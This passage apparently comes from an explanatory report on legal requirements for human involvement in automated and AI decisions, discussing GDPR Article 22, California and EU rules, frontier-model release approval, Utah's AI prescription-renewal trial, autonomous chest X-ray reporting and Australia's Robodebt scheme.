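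In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions made from 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. If the reviews stayed low, the software deactivated the accounts permanently. The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained. Part of the fine was for not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has ended these practices and appealed, and no court has made a final ruling.

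Uber had built the system itself, but Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the duty under Article 22 doesn't depend on who built it. A benefits agency that bought its tool from Google would owe claimants the same duty. Article 22 does not require the organisation to name the reviewer, and the organisation is liable if the review is missing or only nominal.

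British law on automated decisions has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions to be made without a human, as long as people can learn about them, object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, has advised that reviewers should have real influence on the outcome and should not routinely apply the system's recommendation.

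A regulator who judged reviewers by how often they overrule an accurate system would be misled, because that rate is low even when reviewers catch many of the errors. The benefits agency's approvers catch 40% of the errors, yet they correct only 20 of the 9,360 decisions they see each month, or 0.2%. If they signed everything unread, the rate would be zero, which looks little different. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence of meaningful involvement.

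### Doctors who have to decide denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets a health plan or insurer refuse care as not medically necessary only if a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issue, makes the decision. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on these grounds. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

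Signing without consulting the patient's file would not meet this standard, so reviews like those former Cigna employees described would violate the statute if it covered the plan. The statute doesn't set a minimum review time, so a reviewer with a quota could still look at a file very briefly. It also covers only decisions against the patient, so an insurer can let software approve care. This makes sense if the main worry is that patients go without treatment.

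State regulators can fine a health plan that breaks the rule, and a wilful violation is a crime. Patients can also ask for a fresh decision on a denial through an independent medical review, without having to prove that the first reviewer was careless. But many Californians fall outside the law because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

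### Overseers whom the organisation appoints

The EU's AI Act places duties on the organisation before anything has gone wrong. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

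High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so the agency's tool would probably count as high-risk if the agency were in the EU. The Act would then require competent overseers, but it wouldn't require them to approve every decision or have their names on rulings. An official who monitors error rates and can switch the tool off could satisfy Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR might still require somebody to look at the cook's case.

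The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

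The word "separately" is important. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches, and each of two officers would accept 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, 4 false matches would get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between AI models, 8 would get through. If the second officer trusts the first, all 20 that the first accepts would get through. The police or a company could lower the number by hiding the first officer's verdict from the second, but both officers would still see the same photograph, and a blurred one could mislead them both.

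These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits, recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations that break them will then face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. Public bodies may face smaller fines or none, because each country decides whether and how much to fine them.

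A fine does not compensate the person harmed. The cook would need to claim compensation under national public liability law or win an appeal. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective software even if nobody proves they were at fault. It covers injuries and damaged property, but not purely financial losses such as missed benefits.

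### Who approves a frontier model

The laws on frontier models, the most capable models available, require less of the individual who approves a release than Rule 11 requires of a lawyer who signs a ten-page motion. Yet a dangerous fault in a frontier model could affect a great many people, while a drafting error at the agency affects one claimant.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures this happens. The law does not specify who must make the decision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. The version that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 required a developer's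 safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to release a model only if they have judged its most serious risks acceptable. They have to divide responsibility for these risks among managers who own them, a body such as a board committee that oversees them, and others who provide support and independent assurance. They also report their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, but they don't have to tell the public who held which role.

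The companies' own policies come closest to identifying an approver. They revise these policies often, so the table gives the version.

| Policy | Who makes the final decision | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates | An internal safety group advises, and a board committee oversees the process |
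| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | An "appropriate" corporate governance body | The policy does not identify the individuals |

OpenAI's policy expressly makes the chief executive or designee responsible for accepting the risks that remain. Tests cannot settle whether to accept those risks, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment show how much judgement the decision involves. A chief executive has powers that the benefits agency's approvers lack, since nobody else in the company can easily overrule a decision to delay a model and order more tests. But the same person answers for the company's revenue, and a delay may help a competitor. Anthropic's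 requirement of a second signature helps only if the officer can refuse to sign without losing the job.

These policies impose very little on decision-makers who turn out to be wrong. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and RAISE allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the company pays in both cases. Neither law has an equivalent of Britain's Senior Managers Regime, under which a regulator can fine the responsible executive. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company that these laws classify as large, since its annual revenue must exceed $500 million. People harmed by a model would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

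SB 53 makes a developer's published promises enforceable by requiring it to follow its own framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of OpenAI's own text. A developer therefore takes more legal risk by stating exactly who must approve a release, and on what evidence, than by referring vaguely to "appropriate" governance, because precise commitments make violations easier to prove.

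## Decisions that take effect without a human approver

Much of the law on automated decisions would have the benefits agency give its approvers more time, training and authority. The agency could instead do without approvers and let every decision that passes the automated check take effect.

### The case for removing the approver

The benefits agency's approver corrects 20 of the 50 wrong decisions made each month, so the review reduces errors as long as the approver wrongly changes fewer than 20 right ones. If a better model made only five wrong decisions a month, the same approver would correct two, and wrongly changing two right decisions among more than 9,000 files would cancel the benefit. An approver who keeps changing right decisions at the same rate will eventually do more harm than good as the AI improves.

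Approval also delays decisions. If it adds a week to each one, 468 claimants wait an extra week for every error the approver corrects, and some of them have no other income.

The approvers' 780 hours might also be more useful for hearing appeals. The approvers now correct about 16 of the 40 wrongful refusals. If the agency let all decisions take effect without approval, half of the 40 people appealed, and officials corrected 80% of those cases, 16 people would still get their money. Even if a quarter of all 2,340 refused claimants appealed, hearing each appeal for an hour would take only 585 hours. However, the 16 would have to manage without benefits while they waited, and nobody would appeal a wrongful payment.

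### AI alone and AI with a person

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was better than the people, but the combination beat both when the people were better.

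Most of these experiments predate current language models, but the pattern gives a simple reason for the losses. A person who is less accurate than the AI can improve its answers only by knowing when to overrule it, and many people can't tell when to do so.

Studies of physicians using language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than those without it. In a 2025 trial on treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, so their involvement neither measurably improved nor worsened the model's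 score.

An AI system's score on written cases can greatly overstate how well it does with patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full text. Members of the public who described the same cases to the models in their own words identified a relevant condition in less than 35%, partly because they left out important details. A doctor could fill such a gap by asking the right question, but an approver who only reads the finished result could not.

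In the Swedish MASAI breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk, and most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. According to the final results, published in January 2026, slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer that appeared between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial supports removing the second reader for most mammograms, but it did not test removing both, because at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

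Most of these studies measure average accuracy, which can hide how serious the errors are. A doctor who introduces a few harmless errors but stops one fatal prescription may be well worth keeping as a reviewer.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The law normally reserves this for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own rules for a limited period. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though it is titled a draft. It lists 192 drugs that the system may renew, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

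The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system also looks up the prescription in a pharmacy database. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement reduces doctors' review of renewals in three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases. After seven months the trial was still in the first phase, so doctors were still approving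 every renewal.

Doctronic advertises a different result on its page about the *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, saying the system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the diagnoses in that study matched in 81% of cases.

The trial's results are less impressive. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

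The rule of three cannot give an upper bound here because the doctors questioned some of the renewals. Fierce Healthcare also calls the sample small but does not give its size.

The 97% figure is also generous, because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Nobody rechecked those the first doctor had wrongly accepted. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had not asked about. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe without a doctor.

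In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to Utah's medical board, state officials say that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Some of the 9% disagreement with Doctronic's AI is therefore probably ordinary disagreement between doctors, and a doctor's verdict is not a perfect standard. But the state has set a stricter test for Legion, another company with a renewal trial. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would mean about 23.

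The AI also passed 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but it could let more unsuitable renewals through, so doctors would have to measure the agreement rate again.

### The dispute over the trial

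In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day, arguing that the trial was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but not to begin the second.

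The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a better argument for automation. It points out that many prescription renewals get much less attention than critics implied when they compared the AI with a doctor who knows the patient and has a complete medical record. Doctors often approve refill requests from a queue with little review, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If requiring approval makes patients run out of medicine, it can seriously harm them even when every decision is correct.

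The memorandum concedes that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. An out-of-date record also matters most in long-term treatment. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, who heads the medical board, gives the example of a patient on blood thinners who has since developed a stomach ulcer, which can make the drug dangerous.

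The state's description of its drug list is not fully consistent either. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone and current laboratory values for three drugs that prevent clots. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Perrone reports that the state has since removed a drug for that condition.

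About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident, according to the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It has since started an outside evaluation and formed a working group with the medical board.

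Utah has meanwhile expanded its experiment, which by October included trials by four companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the state has also authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, although doctors must review every case.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, every renewal carries the name of an affiliated doctor, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", and counts as that doctor's practice of medicine. In the third phase, most renewals would therefore have a named doctor who was answerable for them but had never seen them. That doctor could explain the general rules for renewing a drug, but not why a particular patient got it.

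Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a doctor who merely lends their name to the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, but the name then serves little purpose beyond giving the patient someone to sue. The agreement also preserves patients' legal remedies, including those against Doctronic, and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state offices that run the trial.

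Doctronic tried to limit those remedies in its earlier terms. According to the state's memorandum, those terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the cap for renewals, and it later told the medical board that Doctronic had updated its terms. The current terms exempt renewals from the disclaimers for the company's general AI tool, but they still send most disputes to private arbitration instead of court unless the patient opts out.

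Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Arbitration could delay an answer, since an arbitrator's decision does not bind courts. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, so an injured patient who wins would probably get paid, but the patient may first have to work out whether to claim against the company, the doctor or both.

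### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the CE mark for ChestLink, a system that reads chest X-rays. The mark allows a medical device to be sold in the EU. When ChestLink classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the final report without a radiologist. It leaves the other X-rays to people.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialists had found 1,100 of these abnormal. ChestLink wrongly cleared ten of the abnormal X-rays, or 0.9%, while the hospitals' radiologists had missed 28% in their original reports. ChestLink cleared one of the 617 X-rays with critical findings, while the radiologists had missed about 40. Some of the radiologists' omissions may have been findings they already knew about or thought unimportant,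 but the difference is large.

The 0.9% is the false acceptance rate. ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, ten of which were abnormal, so the residual error rate was 7.7%. It was that high because nearly three quarters of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. In a clinic where one in five does, the same system would clear about 224 normal X-rays and two abnormal ones per 1,000 patients, and fewer than 1% of its "normal" reports would be wrong. A health service should therefore let ChestLink report alone where most patients are well, after measuring its errors there.

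No radiologist is accountable for an X-ray that ChestLink wrongly clears. The hospital that chose the system may be liable under national law, and the manufacturer may have to pay if the product was defective. A missed abnormality does not by itself prove a defect, since even a system that works as promised will miss some. Compensation is easier to get in Denmark, where a public scheme can pay without proof of negligence if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. The patient can then receive money without an explanation from anyone who looked at the image.

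### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded that people repay welfare benefits. It was much simpler than a language model. A computer compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their yearly income in tax records. When the two did not match, the scheme often divided the yearly income evenly across all 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

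Suppose a cook earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives the cook an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The cook appears to have hidden half a year's wages and to owe money for benefits that were correctly paid.

Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for records. The scheme left that work to the recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

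An approver who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted these debts, because the arithmetic was correct and the error was in the rule. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful unless the law changed, but the scheme went ahead. An official who had to obtain payslips before signing would have discovered many of the errors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

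The commission blamed ministers and senior public servants rather than the computer or a single official. It criticised them for starting the scheme without a proper legal basis and for defending it as evidence of the problem accumulated. It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding. In a sealed chapter, the commission also referred some people for possible civil or criminal action.

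In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission had also heard from families of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

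### What separates the cases

Four differences help to explain why automation may be defensible in one case and disastrous in another.

| | Utah's renewals | Normal chest X-rays | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate | Agreement with doctors, in a small sample | 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays cleared in the Danish study | No adequate measurement before launch |
| Reversible harm | Often, but not if a drug causes a severe bleed | Not always, since a delay can make a cancer untreatable | The money, but not the distress or the deaths |
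| Working appeal | The patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor | Patients rarely know that a report is wrong | Tribunals cancelled individual debts while the scheme continued |
| Party that pays | The company or the doctor, with the division unsettled | The hospital, the manufacturer or a compensation scheme | The government, after years of litigation |

Measuring the errors would have been the cheapest way to stop Robodebt. Even if only one debt in 20 had been wrong, staff would have found about 15 errors by comparing 300 of the calculated debts with payslips. Payslips are also a better standard than the doctors' agreement used in Utah, because they show what a person earned, while agreement shows only that a doctor reached the same conclusion.

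An appeal works best when the person affected can tell that something is wrong. People who received a Robodebt notice often knew that they had reported their income correctly. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to a level where they would have become widely known, and it kept using the method on other people. Appeals therefore need to correct the rule as well as the individual case. If the laid-off cook wins an appeal because the agency used a repealed rule, the agency should reopen every refusal that relied on that rule.

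Patients whose X-rays were wrongly cleared cannot appeal in this way, because they believe they are well. The health service has to find the errors itself by having radiologists reread a sample. It also needs a lower error rate before it removes the radiologist, since the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone notices the error.

Having a party that pays compensation is not enough on its own. The Australian government could always afford to compensate the scheme's victims, but it did so only after a long legal fight, and the prospect of paying did not stop the scheme. Holding an organisation strictly liable would prevent more harm if claims were resolved quickly and the cost came out of the budget of whoever ran the system.

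The benefits agency could start by letting software approve payments but not refuse them, as California's law does for health insurers' decisions about care. About ten of the 7,020 payments that nobody reads each month would then be wrong. These errors may be hard to reverse, because a claimant who has spent the money on rent may be unable to return it, and an agency that demanded it back years later would repeat part of what made Robodebt harmful. The agency could instead write off overpayments that were its own fault. If each was worth $4,000, this would cost $40,000 a month. Approvers who caught four of the ten would save $16,000, but their time would be worth about $23,000, so writing off the errors would be cheaper than having people look for them.
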